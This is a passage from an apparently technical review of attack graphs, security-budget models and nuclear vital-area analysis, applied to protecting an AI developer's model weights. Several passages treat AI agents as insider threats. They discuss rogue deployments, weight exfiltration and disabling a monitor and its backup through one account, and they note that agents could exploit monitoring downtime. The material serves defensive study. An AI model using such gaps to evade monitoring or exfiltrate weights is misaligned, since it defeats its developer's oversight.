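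The integer program found the best fixed sets in a tenth of a second or less on a desktop computer. Another exact method, which exploits the tree-like shape in a different way, took more than four hours on the largest network with five blocks and could not handle three of the six cases. The worst-case hardness that Jha and colleagues proved is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular kind of network will take, and a defender also needs to know the graph's shape.

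In randomised blocking, the defender draws the set of links at random, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome. This was usually better than any fixed set. In the largest network with ten blocks, it reduced the attacker's chance of success from 0.117 to 0.023. The exception was the 5,997-point network with ten blocks, where no randomised plan could have helped noticeably and the approximate method did slightly worse. Randomisation may also be awkward in practice, since a company could more easily vary which links it monitors from day to day than revoke people's permissions at random.

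### Networks that change

Guo and colleagues assume that the defender knows which links are removable and that the graph does not change. Ngo argues that neither assumption fits real networks. Microsoft recommends dividing a network into tiers so that nothing in a less privileged tier can control anything in a more privileged one. Everyday work erodes this separation. A new path to the most privileged tier appears when an administrator signs in to an ordinary office computer, or when somebody with two roles gets the permissions for both. In one set of networks that Ngo cites, about 70% of users had at least one path to that tier. A set of blocks that was optimal for an earlier version of the graph may therefore leave a new path open.

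Ngo's thesis involves administrators in two ways. In the first, a program shows the administrator a complete attack path, and the administrator chooses which of its links to remove. This repeats until no path is left or the limit on questions is reached. This is the hitting-set problem again, except that the administrator picks the element to hit in each set, so the program doesn't need the cost of each removal in advance. An earlier method presented one link at a time, and Ngo notes that it could not guarantee to eliminate every path. The second approach applies each answer to all links with the same security features, so the administrator doesn't have to make the same decision repeatedly. For both approaches, Ngo proves that finding the best order of questions is computationally intractable, and uses faster approximate methods instead.

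Sometimes the administrator cannot remove enough links to close every path, because people need the permissions for their work. For such networks Ngo proposes honeypots, which are decoy machines or accounts that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and looks for the places where they would intercept the most attackers. Ngo tested the placement on synthetic graphs and on data from real Active Directory networks, where logins change the graph from hour to hour. Placements that were optimal for a static graph performed poorly as the graph changed, so Ngo chooses places that do well across many snapshots of the network. A version that groups similar snapshots together came close to the best possible result and remained fast on large graphs.

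## Experiments on dividing a security budget

In most of the examples so far, a control is either in place or missing. In practice a developer can protect a step to different degrees, for example by hiring more reviewers or buying better monitoring, so it has to decide how much to spend on each step. In mathematical models, putting the whole budget on a minimum cut is the best strategy only under fairly narrow conditions. In laboratory experiments, most people spend some of the budget elsewhere even when those conditions hold.

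### When the minimum cut is the best investment

Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, consider a defender who can spend money on any link of an attack graph. If the attacker's chance of getting through a link is p₀ without any spending, x units of spending reduce it to

p = p₀ · e^(−x).

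Each unit spent on a link multiplies the attacker's chance of getting through it by about 0.37, so two units reduce the chance to 14% of its starting value and three units to 5%. An attacker has to get through every link on a route, so the chances multiply and only the total spent along the route matters. Once the defender has spent the money, the attacker takes the route with the best chance of success.

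Suppose there is a single target and every link is completely open at the start (p₀ = 1). Abdallah and colleagues prove that it is then optimal for the defender to divide the budget B equally over a minimum cut, meaning a cut with the fewest links. If that cut has N links, then by Menger's theorem, a relative of the max-flow min-cut theorem, the graph contains N routes that share no link. The budget has to cover all of these routes, so under any plan at least one gets B/N or less. Spending B/N on each link of the cut achieves the best possible minimum, because every route crosses the cut and so gets at least B/N.

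The attacker's best chance is therefore e^(−B/N). With a budget of 6, it is 14% if the minimum cut has three links, 5% if it has two and 0.25% if it has one. Doubling the three-link system's budget to 12 would still leave the attacker a 1.8% chance. In this model, redesigning a system so that all routes pass through one link can therefore reduce the attacker's chance more than doubling the budget.

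The best plan is often not unique. If a graph has two bottlenecks in a row, the defender can divide the money between them in any proportion, and every route still gets the full budget. Defence in depth along a single route therefore requires no extra spending in the model. A defender who doubts that any one control will hold has a good reason to split the money, although doing so doesn't improve the result under the formula.

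The proof only holds if all routes are equally easy before any spending. For example, suppose an attacker has two separate one-step routes, with starting chances of 50% and 5%, and the defender has a budget of 2. An equal split leaves the attacker an 18% chance on the easier route. Spending the whole budget on that route reduces the chance to 7%, close to the 5% on the other.

Money also has to work equally well on every link. *BASCPS* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020) adds a sensitivity s to the formula, so that p = p₀ · e^(−s·x). A bottleneck that is already well secured may have a low sensitivity, because the easy improvements have been made. In the paper's simulations, defenders move money away from the critical links as the other links become more sensitive to spending.

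The cut to guard is then the one that takes the least work to protect, rather than the one with the fewest links. In the weights example, suppose one unit of protection takes two weeks of work on the stolen credential (a) or the compromised server (c), and six on the unnoticed transfer (e). Twelve weeks split evenly between a and c add three units to each, which reduces the attacker's chance on both routes to 5% of its starting value. Twelve weeks on e add two units and reduce it only to 14%.

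### More than one thing to protect

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) finds that a defender should put the whole budget on the minimum-weight cut if only one point in the graph has value to the attacker. If other points also have value, the defender in the same model should use defence in depth, with half the budget on the first link and half on the last.

*The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2021) examines how to divide a security budget in networks such as those in cars, where every component causes some loss if an attacker compromises it. If the components form a single chain, the whole budget goes to the entry point, because protecting it also protects everything behind it.

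The best plan changes when there is a second entry point, such as Wi-Fi alongside Bluetooth, and both lead to a shared component that leads to the target. Let L be the loss from a compromised entry point and D the expected further loss once the attacker is past it. If D is larger than L, the best plan spends ln(D/L) on the shared component and divides the rest equally between the entry points. For example, if D is about 7.4 times L, the shared component gets 2 units. A budget of 6 then leaves 2 for each entry point, and a budget of 10 leaves 4 for each. The shared component gets none of the extra money, even though it is a bottleneck, because spending there doesn't protect the entry points.

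An AI developer's staff accounts and internal servers have value beyond being steps towards the model weights. A budget that accounts for the compromise of any of these assets should be less concentrated than one that counts only the theft of weights.

### An intruder who is already inside

The investment models assume that the attacker starts outside and that the defender spends once. Cut-The-Rope, a mathematical game about slow and stealthy attacks, drops both assumptions. *Cybersecurity AI* describes an intruder who is already in the system, at a point unknown to the defender, and moves towards the target at its own pace. The defender inspects one point per round. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) compares the rounds to working days or shifts, and an inspection to checking a machine for suspicious activity, updating it or changing its passwords. If the defender inspects a point on the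 intruder's route in time, the intruder falls back to an earlier point and has to repeat the work. Otherwise the intruder moves one step closer to the target.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes two lemmas about where a defender should inspect. The first is that the best positions form a cut with as few points as possible. The second is that if there are several such cuts, the defender should choose the one nearest the target. The first lemma probably holds because the defender has only one inspection per round, so a single position would get every inspection, while each of four positions would get a quarter of them on average. The second makes sense because an intruder who starts at an unknown point may already have passed a cut further out.

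In the weights example, an intruder who already has access to the weights has passed both a and c, so money spent on them is wasted. Only e, the control on outgoing data, still stands in the way. Oruganti and colleagues recommend guarding the entrance, while Cut-The-Rope recommends guarding the exit, because the models use different assumptions about where the attacker starts and how valuable the assets along the way are. The assumption that the intruder is already inside is probably the better one for an AI agent that works in a developer's data centre.

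The lemmas still assume that the intruder follows a route in the graph and loses progress whenever an inspection hits that route. Inspections that often miss would weaken the result, as with the sensor on the database machine in the previous section. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (2018) makes its assumption about detection explicit. It studies a defender who marks suspicious data and sets traps for it, and proves that the traps belong at the minimum cut if the chance of detection is the same at every point.

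### How people divide a budget

All these results describe an ideal defender. Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues also model a defender who misjudges risk in a way that psychologists have often observed, by overestimating low probabilities and underestimating high ones. They use a standard formula for the perceived probability:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

At α = 1 the defender sees probabilities correctly, and smaller values mean more distortion. Spending a tenth of a unit on a completely open link reduces the attacker's chance of getting through from 100% to 90%, but to a defender with α = 0.6 it seems to fall to 78%. Because the first bit of spending on any unprotected link seems more effective than it is, this defender spreads the budget across links.

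Suppose a graph has a bottleneck at each end and two parallel branches of two links each in the middle. With a budget of 5, an ideal defender spends everything on the bottlenecks and leaves the attacker a 0.7% chance of success. The defender with α = 0.6 spends about 1.85 on each bottleneck and 0.33 on each of the four branch links. Each route gets only 4.35 units, because spending on one branch does not protect the other, and the attacker's chance rises to 1.3%.

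Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 91 students at Purdue University and analysed the decisions of 87. Each student divided 24 units among the links of a network and played ten rounds on each of five networks. A computer attacker saw the student's choices and attacked the weakest route. A successful defence paid about $4.30 if the round was drawn for payment, and the students earned $20.10 on average for about 45 minutes.

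In three of the networks, two branches, each with two links, met at a point, and a single shared link led from there to the asset. The shared link was therefore the minimum cut. The networks differed only in the formula relating units to protection. In the first, x units on a link stopped an attack with probability 1 − e^(−x/18.2), which matches the investment model. The second used the same formula with weaker protection per unit. In the third, the probability was (x/70)^0.4, so the first unit on a link added far more protection than later ones. These formulas give the following chances of a successful defence.

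| Division of the 24 units | First network | Third network |
|---|---|---|
| all 24 on the shared link | 73% | 65% |
| 16 on the shared link, 2 on each other link | 67% | 74% |
| 4 on the shared link, 5 on each other link | 54% | 71% |

In the first network, spreading the units almost evenly leaves the defender 19 percentage points worse off. In the third, spreading them is better than putting everything on the bottleneck. Both networks have the same graph, so a defender cannot decide whether to concentrate spending from the graph's shape alone. The defender also needs to know how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines.

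Woods and colleagues note that this relationship is hard for outsiders to observe, because companies keep their security spending confidential and often reveal breaches only months or years later. If a few basic precautions at each step stop many attacks, as in the third network, an AI developer should take them at every step before spending heavily on a bottleneck.

Putting all units on the shared link was the best choice in the first two networks, but only 26.4% of students did so in the first and 16.1% in the second. In the third network, where this was a mistake, 13.8% did so. In each network, about 40% of students put less on the shared link than even a severe misperception of probabilities could explain.

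A fourth network had a link on which an ideal defender would spend nothing, however distorted the defender's view of probabilities. About a third of the students spent nothing on it, but 46% put more than one unit on it on average. The fifth network had two separate routes, one with five links and one with two. Over half of the students gave more to the longer route, whereas the theory predicted that they would split the budget equally or give more to the shorter one.

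To test the explanation based on probabilities, Woods and colleagues measured each student's α in a separate task, where the student played the attacker and chose between two routes. In one choice, the first route had two steps with success probabilities of 42% and 41%, and the second had a 6% step followed by a certain one. The first route is much better, with a 17% chance of success compared with 6%, but a student who strongly overestimates small probabilities may prefer the second.

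Students with a more accurate sense of probability did put more of their budget on the shared link in the first two networks, but the correlations were weak (0.26 and 0.23). They also spent less on the useless link, which the theory does not predict. Woods and colleagues suspect that the task partly measured general reasoning ability.

Woods and colleagues then looked for other patterns in the data and found two habits. Some students divided the units evenly over the available links, as some savers do with the funds in a pension plan. Others preferred to stop the attacker early or late on the route, even though the game showed only the final result. Spreading units evenly and preferring to stop attacks early were both associated with lower spending on the shared link in all three networks. After these habits and the students' backgrounds were taken into account, the evidence for a direct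 effect of misjudged probabilities was clear in the third network, marginal in the second and absent in the first. The researchers had not planned to test for the two habits, so that part of the explanation needs a new experiment.

The *BASCPS* study, which involved several of the same researchers, tested 145 students and found similar results. 27% put all 24 units on the critical link, and 29% put nothing on a useless link. Practice helped only a little. Over ten rounds, 32% of the students improved, 41% showed no learning and 27% got worse.

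Abdallah and colleagues also calculated how much loss such habits could cause in two realistic systems, an electricity network with a solar generator and a charging station, and an industrial control system. They compared the results with an earlier method, which assumes that defenders guard the minimum cut. When defenders misjudged probabilities, the loss was up to 3.3 times what the earlier method predicted in the electricity network and up to 3.6 times in the control system. When defenders insisted on spending something on every link, the factors reached 8.3 and 826. The calculations involved no real attackers, and the factor of 826 mainly shows how steep the formula is, since removing about 6.7 units of protection from a route multiplies the risk by that much.

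Spreading a budget can also protect other defenders. In an example from Abdallah and colleagues' theoretical paper, one defender has a budget of 5 and an asset that lies on the way to a second defender's asset. The second defender has a budget of 20. If fully rational, the second defender spends it all on the last link, which does nothing for the first. If the second defender misjudges probabilities and spreads the money, some of it protects the first defender's asset, and their combined expected loss falls from 16.42 to 1.13. Two teams at the same company could get this benefit deliberately by planning their budgets together.

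Students may not behave like security staff. Woods and colleagues cite a survey of thirteen studies that compared students with professionals. Only one found that the professionals behaved more as standard economic theory predicts. Another study they cite found that security professionals calculate expected values better than students but are also biased. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that people relying on intuition tend to underfund bottlenecks, but they do not measure how large the error is at a real company, where managers can use software and discuss their plans for weeks.

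### Dividing the budget by centrality

When the attacker's starting point is unknown or there are several assets to protect, some researchers divide the budget according to centrality, a family of measures of how important a point is in a network. Aleiadeh and Abdallah (2026), in *CBDRA-IS*, propose defences based on several of these measures:

- Degree counts a point's links.
- Betweenness counts how many of the shortest routes between other points pass through it.
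- Harmonic centrality is high for points that are few steps away from the rest of the network.

Their comparison covers 11 attack graphs and includes minimum-cut spending and defence in depth as baselines. Minimum-cut spending is at a disadvantage wherever a graph has several valuable assets, for the reasons shown in Oruganti and colleagues' model. With one target, equally easy routes and the exponential formula, no centrality rule can beat minimum-cut spending, because the proof covers every way to divide the money. The result of such a comparison therefore depends heavily on which graphs and formulas the researchers choose.

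Centrality rules can also overlook a bottleneck. If a single machine joins two large parts of a network, with one link to each, it has a low degree even though every route between the parts passes through it. CERIAS's *PR-DRA* (2025), a project from Purdue University's security research centre, reports that PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, can miss critical points that have few connections. The project therefore added an optimised version, and it also uses minimum-cut links as one of its allocation rules. Its developers do not yet consider the system ready for production. Betweenness would find the machine in the example above, but it counts only shortest routes, and an intruder can take a longer one.

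### Portfolios for an industrial control system

*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) presents CySecTool, a program that chooses among security controls, each of which can affect several links, such as a new login system. For each budget, it finds the portfolio of controls that minimises the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining route. The results form a Pareto frontier, a list of portfolios that can be made safer only by spending more.

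The researchers applied the method to a medium-sized utility company, whose identity they kept confidential. Industrial security engineers supplied the system graph and the suspected attack paths. The model has ten groups of controls, most with several levels of strictness. It includes both direct cost, which is money, and indirect cost, which is inconvenience to staff. Removing someone's permissions has a direct cost of 1 and an indirect cost of 40, whereas replacing the controllers that run the machinery has a direct cost of 100 and almost no indirect cost.

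| Portfolio | Direct cost | Indirect cost | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| no controls | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| low cost | 269 | 898 | 0.05 |
| medium cost | 1,124 | 1,230 | 0.025 |
| high cost | 1,505 | 1,868 | 0.01 |
| all controls at the highest level | 2,042 | 2,028 | 0.005 |

The low-cost portfolio reduces the attacker's best chance of success by a factor of more than five, for 13% of the direct cost of the full set. But it causes 44% of the full set's inconvenience, because most of its measures restrict what staff can do. Spending the next 855 units only halves the remaining risk.

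Even the low-cost portfolio contains five controls in different parts of the system, covering removable drives, remote access, user permissions, radio links and logins.

Several different portfolios are almost equally good. One includes a rule that staff may use only company-issued drives. Replacing that rule with monthly updates of the site's machines changes the attacker's best chance from 0.05059 to 0.05057, raises the direct cost from 269 to 303, and lowers the indirect cost from 898 to 834. A defender can choose between such portfolios on other grounds, such as which one staff are more likely to follow.

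The inputs are too rough for differences this small to mean much. Buczkowski and colleagues estimated each kind of attack's chance of succeeding without controls by counting its documented examples in a public database and dividing by ten. They graded each control on a four-point scale, where "high" multiplies the attacker's chance by 0.2 and "medium" by 0.5. If a control on the attacker's best route deserved "medium" instead of "high", a chance of 0.05 would become 0.125, a bigger change than the step from the low-cost to the medium-cost portfolio.

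In the model, the company's existing controls were neither secure nor cost-effective. Nobody tested this result against real attacks, and Buczkowski and colleagues say the tool's choices still need to be compared with practitioners' choices.

Zhang and Malacaria, in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, warn that errors in security metrics can significantly change a model's recommendations. They propose two methods that allow for uncertainty about how well controls work. One method minimises the maximum regret. It calculates how far each portfolio of controls falls short of the best portfolio for each plausible set of effectiveness values, then chooses the portfolio whose largest shortfall is smallest. An AI developer with only rough estimates for its controls could use the same approach to avoid a plan that is ideal for one set of guesses but poor for others.

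## Nuclear plants: choosing which areas to guard

Nuclear power plants have the longest record of using cut sets to guard against deliberate attack. Since the late 1970s, engineers have used fault trees to decide which parts of a plant to guard most closely, a procedure called vital area identification. A vital area is a room or other enclosed space that needs its own barriers, alarms and access checks, because a saboteur inside it could help cause a dangerous release of radioactive material. The procedure produces a prevention set made up of places instead of events. Hockert and Beck (2005), in *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities*, explain that it determines "what to protect", and security staff then work out "how to protect" it.

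### From all safety equipment to a minimum set

US regulators first dealt with sabotage at power reactors in 1967, in an order to a single utility, and a general security regulation followed in 1977. In January 1978 they issued a guideline that counted essentially all safety-related equipment as vital, starting from the list of equipment that must survive an earthquake. Most safety functions have several redundant systems, so a plant that followed the guideline had to guard all of them.

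The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Vital Equipment/Area Guidelines Study* (1988) reports that eight separate teams reviewed the plants' security plans, and that their results varied because they were unsure what counted as vital. About two-thirds of the plans they approved probably fell short of the guideline in some way.

The guideline also divided areas into two types. In an area of the first type, a saboteur could succeed without going anywhere else, so the area is a minimal cut set with one element. Areas of the second type mattered only in combination with others. Guarding the first type more heavily would make sense, but no regulation required this, and the distinction had no practical effect.

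In 1979 Varnado and Ortiz of Sandia Laboratories, a US government research centre, warned that guarding every area that contained safety equipment would be expensive and would disrupt operations. They proposed a more selective method in *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification*. By the early 1980s, analysts had applied this kind of method to every nuclear power plant in the United States.

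In the 1988 study, a committee of regulators recommended guarding the pipes and vessel that hold the reactor's coolant, plus one "train" of equipment that could shut the reactor down and keep it safe for at least eight hours. A train is a complete set of equipment for a job, with its own water, power and instruments. Plants usually have at least two, so the proposal to guard just one came much closer to a minimal prevention set than the 1978 guideline did.

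The regulators considered the proposal but did not formally adopt it. According to *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008), the regulators returned to the idea in 1999 and planned a new rule for 2002, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted the work. A wave of applications to build new reactors then prompted an update of the guidance, which Varnado and Whitehead wrote.

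In 1999, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended that safety and security specialists work together to identify the "minimum complement of equipment" to protect. It published its own method in *Identification of Vital Areas at Nuclear Facilities* (2013). The current version, *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), also covers how to find and categorize potential sabotage targets.

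### From acts to areas

Varnado and Whitehead's method has nine steps:

1. List the stores of radioactive material whose release could endanger the public. The main ones are the reactor core and the pool for used fuel.
2. Check whether an attacker could disperse each store directly.
3. Identify the events that could lead to a release indirectly, and the safety systems that would normally prevent one.
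4. Combine all of this in a sabotage fault tree, with a release as the top event.
5. Remove any act that is beyond the abilities of the attacker whom the regulator requires plants to plan for.
6. Replace each remaining act with the areas where somebody could carry it out.
7. Solve the tree for its minimal cut sets. These are the target sets, the combinations of areas that an attacker must visit to cause a release.
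8. Find the prevention sets of the same tree. These are the candidate vital area sets, and guarding every area in any one of them stops every scenario in the tree.
9. Choose one candidate set to protect.

Most of the fault tree already exists, because plants have to analyse their risk of accidents. Security analysts keep the logic of the accident analysis but drop its probabilities, which describe random breakdowns. Because an attacker could cause some unlikely events on purpose, they also put back events that the accident analysis left out as too improbable, and they keep improbable combinations when they solve the tree.

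Steps 2 to 4 include acts that step 5 then removes. If the regulator later assumes a more capable attacker, the full tree remains valid and the analysts only have to repeat the work from step 5 onwards. Similarly, an AI developer has reason to record routes that are too difficult for its current models, because the next model may be able to take them.

Step 6 distinguishes the method from ordinary fault tree analysis. Suppose that a release requires an attacker to disable both a cooling system and its backup. The attacker could disable the cooling system from room R or room S, and the backup from room S or room T. With the same algebra as before, the release needs access to

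(R + S)·(S + T) = R·S + R·T + S + S·T = S + R·T.

The combinations R·S and S·T drop out because S is enough without the other room. The target sets are therefore {S} and {R, T}. Swapping AND and OR gives

S·(R + T) = R·S + S·T,

so the candidate vital area sets are {R, S} and {S, T}. The plant has to guard room S and can choose between R and T, whereas the 1978 guideline would have required it to guard all three.

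The original tree appears to have two layers of defence, because the attacker has to disable two separate systems. The version with rooms shows that there is only one, because the attacker can disable both systems in a single visit to S. A developer could do the same analysis with accounts and servers. If one administrator account can switch off both a monitoring system and its backup, an attacker only has to gain control of that account to disable both.

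The substitution also makes the problem much smaller. Varnado and Ortiz report that a plant's fault tree may contain millions of combinations of acts, but typically no more than about a hundred combinations of locations. One combination of locations can stand for thousands of combinations of acts, and the defender doesn't need to tell them apart if the same locked door stops them all.

Some acts do not require access to the site. Guarding rooms cannot prevent these, so Varnado and Whitehead assume they will happen and look for areas whose protection is still enough. They also recommend dividing the plant into the smallest areas it could practically guard, because splitting an area later means surveying it again, while merging two needs no new data.

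Varnado and Ortiz acknowledged that a detailed analysis takes several months of work and that the result can depend heavily on the analyst, who may overlook a way for something to fail. To reduce this problem, they were developing generic fault trees for each type of reactor, which analysts could adapt to a particular plant. This works because reactors of one type need the same basic safety functions. AI developers' systems may have less in common, but a shared list of routes to weight theft would still make a company less likely to miss a route that others had found.

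### Choosing among the candidate sets

Every candidate set stops all the modelled scenarios, so the choice depends on other considerations. Varnado and Whitehead suggest three.

Their first consideration is safety. Locked doors and identity checks can delay operators who need to reach equipment in an emergency. A plant could suspend the checks during emergencies, but a saboteur might then cause an emergency to get into other areas. So, all else being equal, it is better to guard areas that operators rarely need to enter in a hurry.

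The second consideration is the ease and cost of protection. Some rooms already have strong walls and few entrances, while others would need rebuilding.

The third is the reliability of the equipment inside. More reliable equipment is less likely to break down during an attack, and maintenance staff need to enter the area less often.

No candidate set is likely to be best in all three respects. Varnado and Whitehead leave the trade-off to engineering judgement or a formal scoring method, and ask the plant to record how each set rated. They also warn that the analysis would be valuable to an attacker, so the plant has to protect the documents too.

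### What the method assumes about an attack

Some of the method's assumptions favour the attacker. Analysts assume that the plant loses outside power at the worst possible time, that nearly all equipment outside the guarded perimeter fails, and that a saboteur who needs to act in a certain order will do so. They may count on an operator to intervene only if the operator has enough time, a safe place to work, approved instructions, suitable training and working equipment, and if the attacker cannot interfere.

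Other assumptions favour the defender. The most important is that no vital equipment breaks down by chance during an attack. Without this assumption, a minimum set would often be too small. Suppose a plant guards one train perfectly and a saboteur destroys the others. If the guarded train fails one time in a hundred when needed, one such attack in a hundred still succeeds. The reliability of the equipment therefore matters a great deal when a plant chooses between candidate sets.

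A saboteur could wait for maintenance, which is more predictable than a breakdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's committee therefore required plants to compensate whenever vital equipment was out of service, for example by posting guards at an alternative location. A developer that relies on a single bottleneck would need a similar rule for periods when its monitoring is down, especially if the AI agents it monitors can see the maintenance schedule.

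Cohn, Sandt and colleagues object in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification* that the method does not consider what happens after a vital area is lost. Security analysts assume that core damage will follow almost immediately, even if equipment elsewhere in the plant could do the same job. Cohn and colleagues are developing an alternative that simulates how the reactor's condition changes after sabotage and accounts for all the systems that could limit the damage. They aim to identify the combinations of targets whose sabotage is realistically likely to damage the core.

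The existing assumption is cautious, so it is more likely to lead to unnecessary protection than to leave a route open. But it doesn't help with planning a response, because it treats an attack that leaves several hours for repairs like one that leaves a few minutes. How much this matters to an AI developer depends on the threat. Once a complete copy of the weights is on somebody else's hardware, the developer can do little to get it back. A rogue deployment in the developer's own data centre can be shut down if staff find it in time, so an analysis that stopped when the deployment began would leave out a large part of the defence.

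### Requiring two blocked events

A candidate vital area set needs only one guarded area in each target set. A related method, Top Event Prevention Analysis, lets the analyst require more than one safeguard. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) traces the method to 1988, when engineers wanted to know which equipment at a nuclear waste facility needed special care. The analyst chooses a prevention level, which is the minimum number of events that the defender must block in every minimal cut set. Level one gives the ordinary prevention sets. Youngblood and Le Blanc applied level two, which provides a backup on every route, to their test model with 96 cut sets.

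Youngblood (2024), in *Allocating Performance Margin Using Multi-Attribute Top Event Prevention Analysis*, gives a small example, a compressed-air supply with three compressors and a nitrogen backup. The supply fails if the nitrogen (N) fails together with any of the following:

- the equipment that all the compressed air passes through (A);
- the first compressor (C1) and the switch to the other two (SW);
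- all three compressors (C1, C2 and C3).

The minimal cut sets are therefore {N, A}, {N, C1, SW} and {N, C1, C2, C3}. At level two, the defender must block both events in the first set and at least two in each of the others. Since N is already on the list, the second set needs C1 or SW as well, and the third needs one of the compressors. This gives

N·A·(C1 + SW)·(C1 + C2 + C3) = N·A·C1 + N·A·SW·C2 + N·A·SW·C3.

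The smallest level-two set is {N, A, C1}. C1 is needed because, if the plant protected only N and A and the protection of N then failed, an attacker could cut off the supply by disabling C1 and SW, both unprotected. An engineer who looked only at the probabilities of random failure would probably have left out C1, because combinations that include it account for only about 0.2% of the risk, but those probabilities are of little use for predicting sabotage.

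Large models are much harder to solve. With 100,000 cut sets and three ways to satisfy the requirement for each, multiplying everything out at once would produce 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ terms. Programs therefore process one cut set at a time and simplify as they go. When the list still gets too long, Youngblood and colleagues keep only the smaller prevention sets. Like the greedy algorithm for computer networks, this can miss the best answer, because a set that is large halfway through may need few additions later.

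### A test with cyber attacks

Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application*, used the method to ask how much of a plant's digital equipment needs protection from cyber attacks. Their plant is imaginary but combines features of several real ones. They modeled attacks on circuit breakers, which control a wide range of equipment, rather than on every digital device. They assumed that an attacker could interfere with any of 308 breakers and added 451 events to the model in which a breaker ends up in the wrong position.

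Adding these cyber events to the model raised the number of minimal cut sets that led to core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel) from 36,000 to 7.5 million, even though the program applied a much stricter cut-off, which discarded more of the unlikely combinations.

Blanchard and colleagues then required two prevented events in every cut set. Where possible, they counted an unlikely equipment failure towards the two instead of a cyber event, since reliable equipment is a form of defence. From more than 100,000 prevention sets, they chose one with as few cyber events as possible. It contained 149 of the 451 cyber events and 86 ordinary failures.

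They tested this choice by assuming that the 149 protected cyber events never happen and that the other 302 always do. Youngblood calls this kind of test "drastic". The table shows the resulting frequency of core damage.

| Assumption | Core damage per year | Compared with no cyber events |
|---|---|---|
| no cyber events | 0.000009 | – |
| 149 events protected, 302 always happen | 0.0003 | 33 times |
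| 10 more events protected | 0.000025 | 2.8 times |

With 149 protected events, core damage would occur about once in 3,300 years of operation, compared with once in 110,000 years without cyber events. No real plant would operate for years with 302 breaker faults, so these figures are not forecasts.

Three kinds of initial disturbance accounted for 95% of the increase. The prevention level probably allowed this because it only counts events. Two ordinary failures may satisfy the requirement for a cut set but still happen together fairly often, and if the disturbance before them is also common, the combination is not rare enough. Blanchard and colleagues therefore ranked the unprotected cyber events by their contribution to the remaining risk and protected the top ten. This reduced the frequency of core damage by a factor of twelve.

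The analysis also covered unplanned reactor shutdowns, which cost the operator money. It required only one prevented event in each cut set, because some of the systems involved are known to have single points of failure. The method selected 56 events, 38 of which were already among the 149 chosen for safety. The same drastic test gave 36 shutdowns a year, compared with 0.58 without cyber events. Protecting seven more events reduced the figure to 0.65. An AI developer could use a similar overlap between goals by prioritizing controls that help against both weight theft and rogue deployment.

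The final selection covers a little over a third of the cyber events in the model. This is a large reduction, but it still leaves well over a hundred events to prevent. A minimum set can still be large, and a real system may have no single bottleneck to guard in place of broad protection.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that the test is extremely pessimistic about the unprotected equipment but may be too optimistic about the rest, since it presumes that protection works. They had not yet analysed common-cause failure either. If a single cause X can bring about both A and B, the requirement for two events becomes

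(A + X)·(B + X) = A·B + X,

and X is enough on its own. A level-two set may then provide only one real layer of defence.

An analyst can raise the prevention level for worse outcomes. In another calculation on the same plant, Youngblood and colleagues required three prevented events in every cut set that led to a large release of radiation before people nearby could evacuate. In 27 of these cut sets, the plant could prevent only two events. In the weights example, {c, e} would also fall short, since it contains only the compromised server and the unnoticed transfer. A developer who wanted three layers on that route would have to add a barrier, and the analysis would show where it was needed.

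### Ranking individual events

Blanchard and colleagues chose the additional events with the Fussell-Vesely importance, one of several measures that rank the events in a fault tree. Let P be the probability of the top event, P₀ its probability if a particular event never happens, and P₁ its probability if that event is certain. Then

Fussell-Vesely = (P − P₀)/P.

This is the "share of risk that vanishes" from the first table for the weights example. Another common measure is the Birnbaum importance:

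Birnbaum = P₁ − P₀.

Weglian explains it as the slope of a line that shows how the top event's probability changes with the event's own. (One of Weglian's slides prints the formula as the ratio P₁/P₀, but the slope is the difference.)

In the weights example, the chance of loss is 0.1 if a compromise of the server (c) is certain and 0.002 if it never happens, so the server's Birnbaum importance is 0.098. The table compares the two measures. (For the server's Fussell-Vesely importance, some analysts count every loss that involves the server, including those that would have happened anyway through the stolen credential. This gives 0.72 instead of 0.71.)

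| Event | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|
| a: stolen credential | 0.28 | 0.0095 |
| b: bypassed approval | 0.28 | 0.019 |
| c: compromised server | 0.71 | 0.098 |
| e: unnoticed transfer | 1 | 0.069 |

The unnoticed transfer has the highest Fussell-Vesely importance because it is in every cut set, while the compromised server has the highest Birnbaum importance.

Fussell-Vesely is the better measure for evaluating a control that reduces an event's probability by a given proportion. Halving the probability of an unnoticed transfer would halve the total risk, while halving the probability of a compromised server would reduce it by about 36%. If the two improvements cost the same, the developer should start with the transfer.

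Birnbaum is better for comparing changes of the same absolute size. If the probability of a compromised server rises from 5% to 6%, the chance of losing the weights rises by 0.00098, compared with 0.00069 if the probability of an unnoticed transfer rises from 10% to 11%. A compromised server has a larger effect because it leaves only one barrier, the control on outgoing data, which fails 10% of the time. An unnoticed transfer does harm only if the attacker has also reached the weights, which has a probability of 6.9%. A defender can therefore use the Birnbaum ranking to find where a small lapse in existing protection would do the most damage.

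An event's Fussell-Vesely importance equals its Birnbaum importance multiplied by its probability and divided by P. The server has the lower Fussell-Vesely importance because a compromise is half as likely as an unnoticed transfer.

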